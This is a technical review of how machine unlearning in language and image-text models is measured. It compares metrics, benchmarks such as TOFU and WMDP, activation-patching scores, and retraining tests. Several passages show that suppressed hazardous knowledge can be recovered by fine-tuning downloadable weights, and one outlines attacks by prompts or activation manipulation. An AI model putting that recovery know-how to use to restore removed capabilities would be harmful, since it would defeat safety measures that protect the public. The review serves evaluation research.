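$I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If a coin toss decides between the two histories, there is one bit of uncertainty about the year. If someone who examines the unlearned weights with any tools they like can do no better than guess the year, the mutual information may be zero. If some procedure recovers the right year 90% of the time, the weights still contain at least 0.53 bits of information about it, even if the model always outputs "I don't know."

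Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, since there is only one history to train on. Deeb and Roger therefore estimate it by retraining the unlearned model on some of the removed facts and testing whether other, unrelated ones come back. They also limit the definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess, because no unlearning method could be expected to stop a model from ruling out answers using general knowledge. For example, anyone who knows roughly what the World Health Organization is can rule out a founding date of a million years ago.

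A model can meet one of these definitions and fail another.

| Model | Matches a retain model | No longer shows the knowledge | Holds no information about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without one document, while others state the same fact | Yes | No | No |
| Trained to reply "I don't know" to questions on the subject | Usually not | Yes, for ordinary questions | Usually not |
| Damaged until it writes nonsense | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
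| Retrained without any source of an unguessable fact | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The case in the first row occurs in practice. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) discusses CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. Its training data did include people's own photographs in which the character appears, and the model could still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse on request. CommonCanvas is therefore a retain model with respect to the copyrighted images, but it would not satisfy a film studio that wanted the character gone. Similarly, the paper notes that a model trained without a particular telephone number may still generate it, because the model has learned what telephone numbers look like.

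Image generators also illustrate the opposite case. Cho and colleagues studied methods for making a model forget Van Gogh's style, which researchers usually score with a style classifier. Two methods scored 98% and 100% because the classifier counted almost none of their pictures as Van Goghs. But when asked for his style, retain models, which had never trained on it, consistently produced one particular wrong style, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds. The unlearned models produced inconsistent or neutral pictures instead. The methods had stopped the style from appearing but had not made the models behave like retain models.

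A metric can therefore be valid for one of these properties and invalid for the others, even on the same data and model. Low accuracy on WMDP may be decent evidence that a model doesn't display hazardous knowledge in multiple-choice tests, but poor evidence that its weights no longer contain that knowledge. When people trust a metric on the basis of TOFU's forget quality and then apply it to WMDP, the property they want to measure often changes along with the dataset, from resembling a retain model to not displaying a capability.

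### Whether suppression should count as unlearning

Yoon and colleagues think the term "machine unlearning" has contributed to the confusion. They would reserve it for cases where someone specifies the forget set exactly and judges success against a model retrained without that set. Training a model to refuse, editing its facts and scrambling its internal representations would need other names, such as suppression, editing or obfuscation. By this standard, TOFU is an unlearning benchmark when used as intended. MUSE partly qualifies, because its privacy test compares the model with a retain model, but its ROUGE metrics simply treat lower scores as better. RWKU measures how robustly a model suppresses knowledge, and WMDP measures how well it suppresses a capability.

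Their main complaint is that a benchmark that rewards a model for failing to give the reference answer will favor the methods that block answers most reliably, and researchers will describe this as progress in unlearning. A model that refuses everything can even get a lower ROUGE score than the retain model, which was never trained on the material to be forgotten, and so appear to have forgotten it better.

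Yoon and colleagues also argue that training data affects more than what a model can recite. Suppose a company trains its model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by a competitor's model, and later has to remove their influence. It could make the model refuse every problem in that collection, but if the model still solves new problems better than it would have without the collection, the influence remains. Yoon and colleagues would therefore test the model on problems from outside the forget set and compare the results with those of a reference model. When full retraining is too expensive, they would accept a smaller retraining study or a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the data, provided that researchers say what the substitute can't establish.

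One reply is that for many purposes it is enough for the model not to answer. A leaked address or a set of unsafe instructions does harm when somebody reads it, and a company that runs a model behind its own interface can control what people read. Yoon and colleagues accept that suppression is often enough, but they object when people describe it as removing training data, or when the application needs the result to survive later changes to the model. Bogen and colleagues similarly argue that suppression would probably not satisfy a statute that explicitly required removing training data, but may be enough in other legal cases, depending on the details.

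For hazardous knowledge, the case for suppression is stronger than the dispute over terminology suggests, because a retain model is arguably the wrong standard. A developer who removed every known paper on a dangerous technique and retrained from scratch might find that the new model could still work out the technique from ordinary biology. That model would be perfectly unlearned in Yoon and colleagues' sense but still unsafe to release. The developer wants a model that can't help with the technique, whatever it was trained on. Yoon and colleagues could agree and reply that the developer should call this goal something other than unlearning. Under either name, comparison with a retain model is not the right test of whether a WMDP score means what the developer needs it to mean.

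How much suppression is enough depends on who might try to get around it, and Deeb and Roger match tests to threats accordingly. Asking the model directly is a suitable test if the concern is that ordinary users will come across the information by accident. If attackers can use clever prompts or manipulate the model's internal activity, a developer can try a sample of such attacks, but other attacks might still work even if those fail. Deeb and Roger's retraining test therefore looks for information that an untried attack might bring out. Someone who already has part of the hazardous material and a copy of the weights could also train the model on that material, so the developer then needs to measure how much data and computing time it takes to make the model useful again. A low score on direct questions could therefore be enough evidence for a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers,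 but it would be of little use for a model that anyone can download.

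## Checking metrics against models whose knowledge is known

Experimenters can fairly easily obtain models whose knowledge is known by inventing facts and choosing which models to teach them to. In 2025, Dorna and colleagues used TOFU to grade 12 metrics on such models. They call this a meta-evaluation because it evaluates metrics rather than models. They looked for faithfulness, meaning that a metric scores models that have the facts above models that lack them, and robustness, meaning that a result showing a model has forgotten still holds after later changes to that model.

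### Sixty models with and without the facts

All 60 models start from Llama 3.2 1B, and the facts tested come from 400 questions and answers about 20 of TOFU's authors. Thirty models learned these facts, ten from the original answers, ten from reworded answers, and ten from Wikipedia-style biographies that Gemini, a Google model, wrote from the same material. The thirty models without these facts all trained on the other 180 authors. Ten of them trained on nothing else, ten also trained on the questions about the 20 authors with wrong answers, and ten also trained on biographies of real celebrities. Each set of ten covers five learning rates (the size of the steps a model takes in training) and two lengths of training.

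The variants help catch metrics that respond to something other than knowledge of the facts. A model trained on wrong answers has learned TOFU's sentence patterns without the facts, so a metric that rewards the pattern will score it too high. A model trained on biographies has the facts but was never trained on them as answers to questions, so a metric that depends on the format may score it too low. This is probably why ROUGE did poorly, with an AUC of 0.79. Thirty models with the knowledge and thirty without it make 900 pairs, and ROUGE scored the model without the knowledge higher in about 190 of them. The truth ratio, with an AUC of 0.95, got about 45 pairs wrong. It compares true and false answers that share a sentence pattern, so the effect of the pattern largely cancels out.

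### Compression and relearning

These 60 models had only ordinary training, but people use the metrics on models that have been through unlearning, where nobody knows for certain how much knowledge is left. Dorna and colleagues therefore checked about 400 models produced by eight unlearning methods for signs that a low score was wrong.

One sign comes from quantisation, which compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely, here in 4 bits. Compression adds no information about the authors, so if the knowledge score rises afterwards, the model presumably already had the knowledge. The other sign comes from relearning, here one more training pass over the forgotten questions and answers. Any model will learn something from that, so the researchers compare the unlearned model's gain with that of a retain model, which is being trained on the facts for the first time. A much larger gain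 in the unlearned model suggests that it is recovering old knowledge, although researchers dispute how safe that inference is.

Let $m$ be the metric's score before the change and $m'$ the score after it, with higher scores indicating more knowledge, and let $\Delta = m' - m$. The two marks are

$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m}{m'},\, 1\right) \qquad\qquad R = \min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{retain}}}{\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}},\, 1\right)$$

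The notation in the 2025 paper is somewhat unclear about which score is "before" and which is "after", so the version here follows the restatement in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, which fits the stated aim of detecting score increases. If compression raises a score from 0.30 to 0.40, $Q$ is 0.75. If relearning raises the retain model's score by 0.10 and the unlearned model's by 0.30, $R$ is 0.33.

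The evaluation excludes models that lost more than 20% of their general usefulness, since nobody would deploy them. For each metric, it also excludes models that never qualified as having forgotten under that metric, so each metric has its own set of models. Robustness is the harmonic mean of $Q$ and $R$, and the overall grade is the harmonic mean of robustness and faithfulness.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Compression | Relearning | Overall |
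|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE against a reworded answer | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (Min-K%) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

For extraction strength, the robustness is 2 × 0.95 × 0.68 / (0.95 + 0.68) = 0.79, and the overall grade is 2 × 0.92 × 0.79 / (0.92 + 0.79) = 0.85. Membership inference separates the 60 models very well, but its results for unlearned models often change when the models are compressed. This is a problem for MUSE, whose privacy score depends on such an attack.

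The overall grade is hard to interpret, so the separate columns are safer to use. Dorna and colleagues chose the harmonic mean partly so that a metric with a constant value, which would be perfectly stable but useless, could not do well. But such a metric has an AUC of 0.5, not 0, so with a robustness of 1 it would get 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67, level with Min-K% and ahead of two of the other membership inference attacks.

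All of these grades come from one TOFU task and one 1-billion-parameter model. Dorna and colleagues still expect that people can apply metrics validated on their models "with greater confidence" to real unlearning, but they say that the findings need extending to more set-ups and that benchmarks like TOFU may not reflect how models realistically learn or unlearn.

Other researchers have adopted the general conclusion more readily than the grades. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) cites the finding that no single metric is both faithful and robust as a reason to report four: forget quality, model utility, the truth ratio and PrivLeak. Of these, only the truth ratio was among the 12 graded metrics in the same form, and the paper leaves out extraction strength, which ranked first. It points out that its four scores come from ordinary questions and can't show whether hostile prompts would bring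 the information back.

### Reading the fact from inside the model

Every metric in the table works from a model's outputs. Dorna and colleagues also tried decoding the internal state at layer 11 of 16, using an output layer trained on the retained authors. Eleven of the 12 metrics then got marks of 0.99 or 1. Because the test barely distinguished between the metrics, they left it out of the grades.

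In May 2026, *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* proposed a better way to do this, the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS). A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Activation patching means replacing a hidden state in one run with the hidden state from another. UDS puts the unlearned model's hidden states into the original model, which still contains the fact, to test whether the original can recover it from them.

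For example, one TOFU question is about Carmen Montenegro's genre. Every model receives the question and the beginning of the answer, "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of", and the experimenter records the log-probability that the original model assigns to "Historical Fiction". The rest of the procedure has two stages.

1. At one layer, replace the original model's hidden states with those of the retain model, and let the original's remaining layers finish the job. The log-probability drops by an amount $\Delta^{(1)}_l$, which shows how much the original knows at layer $l$ that the retain model doesn't. Repeat this for every layer and keep the layers where the drop exceeds 0.05, on average about 11 of the 16.
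2. Do the same with the unlearned model's hidden states, and call the drop $\Delta^{(2)}_l$. If unlearning removed the fact, the drop should be as large as in the first stage. If the fact is still there, the original model can use it and the drop will be close to zero.

For one question, the score is

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta^{(1)}_l \cdot \text{clip}\!\left(\Delta^{(2)}_l / \Delta^{(1)}_l,\; 0,\; 1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta^{(1)}_l}$$

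where "clip" sets any ratio below 0 to 0 and any ratio above 1 to 1. The score for a model is the average over questions. Here 1 means that the knowledge is gone, to the level of the retain model, and 0 means that it is intact, so the direction is the opposite of extraction strength's.

The paper gives figures for a model that had been trained to prefer "I don't know", on a question whose answer is "historical fiction". These are the values for five of its layers:

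| Layer | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop with the retain model's states | 0.053 | 0.346 | 0.838 | 1.299 | 1.713 |
| Drop with the unlearned model's states | −0.059 | 0.039 | 0.088 | 0.299 | 0.436 |

At layer 15, the retain model's states cut the probability of each answer token to about 18% of its former value, while the unlearned model's states cut it only to about 65%. If the negative value is counted as zero, the second row adds up to 0.862 and the first to 4.249, which gives a score of 0.20. With all the layers included, the paper reports 0.209, which means that roughly four fifths of the knowledge remains by this measure.

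An older technique, the logit lens, gives nearly the opposite result for the same question, 0.801. It decodes each hidden state directly with the original model's output layer. If unlearning has slightly changed the form of the information, the output layer can't decode it and the fact looks erased. UDS passes the altered state through the original model's remaining layers, which can often still use it. At the last layer, no layers remain, so the two techniques agree exactly.

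### How far the evidence for the new score goes

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* uses a slightly modified version of Dorna and colleagues' procedure to grade UDS and 19 other metrics on 150 unlearned models. UDS has the highest overall grade, 0.951, with a faithfulness of 0.971 and a robustness of 0.932. The logit lens is next at 0.902, followed by extraction strength at 0.875.

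UDS may have had some advantage in the faithfulness test because it uses a retain model as its reference, and some of the tested models without the facts have the same training data as that reference. But using the retain model doesn't guarantee a high score. CKA, which measures how similar two models' internal representations are, also uses it, and its faithfulness was only 0.648.

The paper calls UDS "dataset-invariant", but in its comparison of methods this means only that people can apply the score directly to a new forget set. Its limitations section says that the evaluation focused on TOFU, and that validating the score on benchmarks such as MUSE and WMDP would strengthen the case for its generality. Nobody has yet shown that the score means the same thing on other datasets.

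The researchers computed UDS for three sizes of Llama model that had never seen half of the 20 authors, and so should score about 0.5. The scores were 0.496 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 0.482 for 3 billion and 0.455 for 8 billion. They fall a little as the models grow, but UDS's scale stays fairly consistent within one family of models and one dataset.

Moving to WMDP would raise two practical problems. First, someone has to mark which words of an answer contain the fact. For TOFU, GPT-5.2 did this by splitting each answer into a lead-in and a name, date, genre or other short phrase. The paper leaves open how to extend this to long answers or to several steps of reasoning, and knowledge of a laboratory procedure is more like those than like an author's birthplace. Second, WMDP has no retain model. In the paper, running only the second stage, which doesn't need one, put the 150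 models in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.994, where 1 is perfect agreement). But this removes the fixed scale from 0 to 1, and with it the cut-off of 0.77 that best separated the models with the facts from those without. Developers could then tell which of two models had lost more knowledge, but not whether either had lost enough.

Clipping also allows a model with badly damaged internal states to score 1, the same as a model that has lost the facts without other damage, so the paper recommends checking general ability alongside UDS.

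### The same metrics with different grades

The 2026 paper regraded all 12 of Dorna and colleagues' metrics on the same TOFU task with a model of the same size. Extraction strength still ranked first, but much of the remaining order changed. ROUGE against a reworded answer fell from 0.72 to 0.209. The truth ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.542, dropping from third place to ninth, while Min-K% rose from tenth to fifth. The rank correlation between the two sets of overall grades is only about 0.43.

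Two things had changed, the robustness formula and the set of unlearned models. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* objects that the old formula punishes rises and ignores falls. Compression can make a model write worse, which lowers ROUGE whether or not the model knows anything, and the old formula gives that full marks. The new one treats both directions alike:

$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|} \qquad\qquad R = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{unlearned}} - \Delta_{\text{retain}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}| + |\Delta_{\text{retain}}|}$$

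If compression raises a score from 0.30 to 0.40, the old formula gives a mark of 0.75 and the new one gives 1 − 0.10/0.70 = 0.86. If the score falls from 0.40 to 0.30 instead, the old mark is 1 and the new one is again 0.86. For relearning, suppose the retain model gains 0.10. An unlearned model that gains 0.30 gets 0.33 under the old formula and 0.50 under the new one, while one that gains only 0.05 gets 1 under the old formula and 0.67 under the new one. The new formula therefore gives lower marks for falls and slow relearning, and higher marks for rises and fast relearning.

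This makes it unlikely that the formula caused the largest changes. The relearning mark for ROUGE against a reworded answer fell from 0.45 to 0.064. The paper attributes ROUGE's low marks to unlearned models regaining their ROUGE scores far faster than the retain model learned, but in that case the new formula gives higher marks than the old one. To get 0.064 this way, a model has to gain about 30 times as much as the retain model.

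The compression results support the same conclusion. Min-K%'s robustness grade rose from 0.48 to 0.923 between the two papers. The new formula turns an old grade of $x$ into at most $2x/(1+x)$, which it reaches when a model's score rises after compression. If both papers averaged their grades over models, the new formula could have raised an average of 0.48 to at most 0.65 on the same models. The rest of the increase must come from the different models or some other detail of the set-up. A metric's robustness grade thus seems to depend heavily on which unlearned models are tested, even when the benchmark and model size stay the same.

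Faithfulness was steadier. No metric's AUC moved by more than about 0.08, and the order hardly changed.

### Ranking the unlearning methods

Grades for metrics matter because people use the metrics to choose between unlearning methods. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods on TOFU using four memorisation metrics that had received good grades, four membership inference attacks and a measure of general ability. SimNPO, which trains the model to treat the unwanted answers as bad ones, ranked first with a score of 0.53. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, ranked last with 0.009.

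When they then left out the membership inference scores, GradDiff moved from last place to first, with 0.87, and SimNPO dropped to sixth, with 0.49. GradDiff had pushed the answers' scores far below those of a model that never saw them, which improves results on memorisation measures but is detectable by membership inference. The retain model scored 0.31 for memorisation and 0.99 for general ability, so the shorter formula would give it about 0.47, below six of the eight methods that are supposed to imitate it.

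The later paper's ranking is different again. AltPO, which trains a model to prefer made-up alternative answers, comes first with 0.784, though Dorna and colleagues had given it 0.15. One likely reason is that the papers tuned the methods differently. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by memorisation and general ability alone, because a real developer would have no retain model to compute the privacy scores with. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* included the privacy scores when choosing settings. Adding UDS to the ranking afterwards only swapped the second and third methods.

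Two good metrics can give very different results for the same method. UNDIAL had the highest UDS of the eight methods, 0.871, which is above the cut-off for erased knowledge, but it scored only 0.091 for privacy because membership inference easily told its model apart from a retain model. Both results could be right, since a model may hold little usable information about the authors and still behave differently from one that was never trained on text about them.

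### When the mix of questions changes the score

Even a metric that works well on every individual question can give a misleading average. The 2026 paper breaks down the UDS of one model that had been trained to answer "I don't know":

| What the answer contains | Questions | Average UDS |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | 0.624 |
| A person's name | 15 | 0.025 |
| A book or other title | 88 | 0.038 |
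| A biographical detail | 75 | 0.049 |
| A description | 162 | 0.042 |
| All | 361 | 0.076 |

The average over the 340 questions that aren't yes/no questions is about 0.042. Yes/no questions make up only 6% of the total, so they raise the model's overall score only to 0.076, which suggests that almost no knowledge has been lost. If half the benchmark's questions were yes/no questions, the same model would score (0.624 + 0.042) / 2 = 0.33 on the same metric.

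The mix of question types can also change how two models rank. Suppose a second model scores 0.20 on every type of question. On TOFU's mix, it looks more thoroughly unlearned than the first model, which scores 0.076. Once yes/no questions exceed about 27% of the benchmark, the first model looks more thoroughly unlearned.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* suggests that "I don't know" works as a kind of negation of a yes/no answer, and so changes the model more deeply. A simpler explanation may be the position of the fact in the answer. In a yes/no answer, the fact is the first word, which is where this model has learned to begin its refusal. For the other question types, the test supplies a lead-in such as "The author's full name is", which takes the model past that point before the measurement starts. If so, the 0.624 partly reflects where the fact sits in the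 sentence. Reporting the score for each question type wouldn't settle this, but it would let readers recalculate the average for a different benchmark.

### The same test with pictures

*Open-MMUnlearning* provides the most informative check on these grades so far. In October 2026, it repeated the procedure on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text, using the MLLMU benchmark, which has pictures of people and questions about their lives. As with TOFU, the model learns the facts through fine-tuning. The researchers again trained some models on original, reworded and biographical versions of the facts, and others on wrong answers or unrelated biographies, with 15 combinations of data and learning rate for each group.

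BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences developed for machine translation, ranked first of the 13 metrics with 0.950. ROUGE followed with 0.921 and the truth ratio with 0.896. The study didn't test extraction strength, which ranked first among the output-based metrics on TOFU.

These overall grades aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the compression mark now uses a score for forgetting instead of a score for knowledge. For example, if compression doubles a model's knowledge score from 0.05 to 0.10, the old formula gives a mark of 0.50. The forgetting score falls from 0.95 to 0.90, so the new mark is 0.90 / 0.95 = 0.95. This helps explain why so many of the compression marks are close to 1.

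Faithfulness doesn't have this problem, since an AUC comes out the same whichever way the metric points, as long as the researcher accounts for the direction. Seven metrics appear in all three studies:

| Metric | TOFU, 2025 | TOFU, 2026 | Images and text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.947 | 0.814 |
| Membership inference (Min-K%) | 0.93 | 0.907 | 0.816 |
| Membership inference (loss) | 0.93 | 0.902 | 0.813 |
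| Membership inference (zlib) | 0.92 | 0.867 | 0.826 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.816 | 0.924 |
| Membership inference (Min-K%++) | 0.81 | 0.816 | 0.586 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.722 | 0.870 |

The two TOFU studies rank these seven metrics almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but the correlation between the first TOFU study and the image study is about −0.3. The truth ratio fell from first place to fifth, and ROUGE rose from last to second. With seven metrics and a few dozen models, the exact figure means little, and several of the image study's AUCs are too close together to rank confidently. ROUGE's move past the truth ratio is harder to dismiss, but the benchmark, the type of model and its size all changed at once, so the comparison can't show which change was responsible.

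Part of the problem may be that the models didn't learn the facts well to begin with. In the paper's comparison of unlearning methods, the fine-tuned model correctly answered 38.8% of the questions about the people to be forgotten, while the retain model, which had never trained on those people, answered 36.7% correctly. On held-out questions about the same people, the retain model did better, by 40.4% to 27.4%. Fine-tuning did have some effect, since the average probability of the correct answers was 0.499 in the fine-tuned model and 0.254 in the retain model, but it hardly changed which options the model picked. If the models in the faithfulness test learned as little, this would explain why multiple-choice accuracy had an AUC of only 0.604. When training has barely taught the facts, a low AUC may be due to the test models rather than the metric.

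## Invented facts added by fine-tuning and real facts learned in pretraining

The three studies that graded metrics against models known to contain or lack the facts being tested all used invented people and added the facts by fine-tuning. A developer who wants to remove hazardous biology has to deal with real facts that the model learned in pretraining. Most comparisons change both whether the facts are real and how the model learned them. When an unlearning method succeeds on TOFU and fails on WMDP, the reason might be that the authors described in TOFU are fictional, that the model learned about them in a short run at the end of its training, or something else, such as the style of the questions.

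### Four combinations

The least familiar combination is invented facts that a model learns from the start of training. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) trains small models only on such facts.

| | Added to a finished model by fine-tuning | Learned in the model's original training |
|---|---|---|
| **Invented facts** | TOFU | Behemoth |
| **Real facts** | MUSE | WMDP, RWKU |

Benchmarks are unevenly spread over these four cells. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists eight earlier benchmarks for models that process images and text. Five use invented facts added by fine-tuning, one uses real facts added by fine-tuning, and two test what a model learned in pretraining.

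Each of Behemoth's facts has a subject, a relationship and an object, all arbitrary codes. For example, the value of relationship 2 for subject 125 might be 48. In the basic version, 120,000 subjects each have six relationships, and each relationship has 400 possible values. A model with 31 million parameters, tiny by current standards, gets 95% of the facts right after 460 passes over the data. Iofinova and Alistarh know all of the model's training data, so they can count exactly what an edit changes. They describe this as trading realism for precise measurement.

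In one experiment by Iofinova and Alistarh, each subject's first relationship determined its second. They then fine-tuned the model to give the same answer to every question about the first relationship, which is how they define forgetting it. When they updated all the weights, the model still answered questions about the second relationship almost perfectly, and anyone could work out the first from those answers. With real facts, an evaluator would often not know that the forgotten fact could be inferred from another.

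Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, come much closer to ordinary pretraining. They pretrained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. In each pair, one model was trained on the web text alone and the other on the same text with extra passages inserted, including biographies with randomly chosen details. The researchers chose at random how often each passage appeared, from never to 256 times, and the insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus. The model trained on web text alone is in effect a retain model for everything they inserted, so a true reference model for knowledge from pretraining is possible at this size, though only for text that the researchers inserted themselves.

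### Why researchers invent facts

The main advantage of an invented fact is that the experimenter knows where the model learned it. If a model can still name the author of *The Shining* after unlearning, the method may have failed, or the forget set may have missed some of the many web pages that mention him. An invented author appears only in the fine-tuning data, so the forget set can include every mention. The experimenter can also control how often each fact appears and how it is worded, and can train a retain model for comparison.

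Invented facts also limit guessing, because a model can't work out a randomly chosen birth year from other facts it knows. Deeb and Roger distrust fine-tuned facts, but they included invented birthdays in their study because they wanted one dataset in which they could be confident that no fact could be inferred from another.

This is a strong case for inventing the facts, but it hardly depends on adding them by fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues insert invented biographies during pretraining and keep nearly all of the control. The advantage of fine-tuning is that it takes far less compute, but the choice of method may matter if facts learned by fine-tuning respond differently to unlearning.

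### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger compared the two kinds of facts directly. Their test needs a collection of facts that don't help anyone to guess one another, and has three steps:

1. Apply an unlearning method to the whole collection.
2. Retrain the unlearned model on four fifths of the facts.
3. Test it on the remaining fifth, which it did not see during the retraining.

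If unlearning has only taught the model to withhold this kind of answer, the retraining should undo the habit, and the remaining facts should come back too. If the facts are gone from the weights, practice on other facts shouldn't help. (A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, where guessing gives 25%.)

They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Facts | Where the model learned them |
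|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, regrouped into ten subject areas with little overlap | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 WMDP questions left after a strict filter for overlap | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Birth years for randomly generated names | Fine-tuning |

Each fifth contained 157 questions, so the model was retrained on 628 and tested on the other 157. Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. GradDiff is a variant of gradient ascent. RMU, which Li and colleagues published with WMDP, disrupts the model's internal activations on the unwanted material. The third method trains the model on randomly chosen wrong answers. All three used plain sentences, such as "Aidan Li was born in 1965", while the retraining and the test used four-option questions. In the main comparison, Deeb and Roger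 only considered unlearning that reduced the model's accuracy on the retained material by no more than 5%.

They summarise each result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

Both accuracies are measured on the untouched fifth. The original model gets the same retraining, so any general benefit from training on the question format should raise both.

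On the three datasets of facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. RMU and GradDiff had clearly lowered the models' accuracy before the retraining, so they would have appeared to work on an ordinary test. Retraining still recovered most of the supposedly forgotten dates in the Years dataset when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on retained material to 25%. Deeb and Roger also retrained the unlearned Zephyr-7B provided by Li and colleagues, and regained most of its lost accuracy on WMDP questions.

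For the birthdays, the recovery rate was below 35% after GradDiff and after training on wrong answers, but still high after RMU. The first two methods therefore seem to have removed most of the information from the weights, whereas none of the three methods did so for pretrained facts.

An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite result for birthdays. By mistake, a few of the randomly generated names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and with that dataset, the retraining did recover the facts. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them and reran the experiment. The new result is the one to rely on, but it is worrying that a few repeated names could reverse the finding. Deeb and Roger warn that they tested only one dataset of fine-tuned facts, and they leave open how easy such facts are to remove in general.

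Deeb and Roger have some evidence that the retraining test works on birthdays. They taught a model birthdays while allowing only the first half of its layers to change, then unlearned them while allowing only the second half to change. This lowered accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 35%, although the information must have survived in the first half. Retraining brought accuracy back up to 83%. The test can therefore expose hidden birthdays in at least this artificial case, but a method that hid each fact in a different place might still escape detection.

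The main birthday experiment used MMLU questions as its retain set, so a method could satisfy every requirement by undoing the whole fine-tuning run. This wouldn't work on TOFU, because the same run teaches the model about both the authors it must forget and the authors it must remember. The birthday result may therefore overstate how easily methods can remove a few of TOFU's authors while keeping the rest.

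### Correcting the recovery rate for guessing

A recovery rate based on multiple-choice accuracy gives credit for guessing. Suppose the original model scores 70% after retraining and the unlearned model scores 62%. The raw recovery rate is 62 / 70 = 0.89. But a model that knew nothing would score about 25%, so only the part above 25% is evidence of knowledge. Writing $a_U$ and $a_O$ for the two accuracies and $c$ for the chance level, the corrected rate is

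$$\frac{a_U - c}{a_O - c} = \frac{62 - 25}{70 - 25} = 0.82$$

Deeb and Roger's main finding still holds after this correction, since a rate of 0.82 means that most of the knowledge came back. Each of their accuracy estimates also has a sampling error of up to about 5.5 percentage points either way. An error of that size in the 62% alone would put the corrected rate as low as 0.70 or as high as 0.94.

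The correction has a much larger effect on low recovery rates. If the original model scored 95% on the birthdays, guessing would give a raw recovery rate of 25 / 95 = 0.26, and the model that had never learned them would reach 31.2 / 95 = 0.33. A raw rate just under 35% could therefore mean that almost none of the knowledge survived, rather than a third of it. So the raw figures of 88% and 35% probably understate the gap between the pretrained facts and the birthdays for those two methods.

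### Real and invented people in image models

Two studies of models that process both images and text also found that fine-tuned facts are easier to remove. Chew and colleagues built GEMMU, a benchmark of 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. They also fine-tuned the models on 40 invented people and 40 invented landmarks to compare with the real ones. They applied the same unlearning methods, with the same settings, to the real and invented people and landmarks.

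One of these methods was negative preference optimization (NPO), a forerunner of SimNPO that makes smaller updates as the unwanted answers become less likely. In both LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, NPO made accuracy on the invented people and landmarks collapse within the first pass over the data, while accuracy on the real ones fell much more slowly. The gap between invented and real facts was smaller when Chew and colleagues averaged over eight methods, because some methods caused almost no forgetting and others severely damaged the model.

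A slower fall doesn't show that a fact is harder to remove, since the method might only need more steps. In the same paper, RMU clearly outperformed another method on LLaVA-1.5-7B at one learning rate, but did much worse than that method at a learning rate five times higher. Using one setting for real and invented facts might similarly favour one of them. Chew and colleagues also did all their fine-tuning and unlearning with LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights instead of the weights themselves, and they note that updating the full model may give different results.

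Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025), in *PULSE*, measured how much unlearning harmed a model's general abilities. They taught LLaVA-1.5-13B about 100 fictional people and had it unlearn 50 of them. In a separate experiment, they had the model unlearn 20 of 45 celebrities it had already learned well in pretraining. They used three methods, all based on gradient ascent or NPO. Accuracy on the people to be forgotten fell in both experiments. They also tested the model on MMBench, which covers general skills such as recognising objects and reading charts. Its score fell by at most about 10% after it unlearned the fictional people and by more than 90% after it unlearned the celebrities.

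The size of that gap is hard to trust because the two experiments had forget sets of different sizes and may also have updated the model differently. Kawakami and colleagues state that they used LoRA for the fictional people, but don't say so for the celebrities. If they updated all the weights for the celebrities, that could account for much of the extra damage. Such choices had a large effect on MMBench in another of their results. Gradient ascent lowered the score from 75.1 to 71.1 when it updated the language model together with the component that connects it to images, but to 48.8 when it updated the language model alone.

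Chew and colleagues' results suggest that forgetting real concepts needn't be so destructive. After they tuned each method separately, one called SCRUB reduced Qwen3-VL's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures of the forgotten concepts from 89% to 3%, while accuracy on the retained concepts fell only from 87% to 84%. But the model still answered 41% of the questions correctly when the concept's name replaced the picture. RMU left an even larger gap, with 2% for pictures and 84% for names, because it had broken the link between the picture and the knowledge but left the knowledge almost untouched.

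### A proof that rests on a strong assumption

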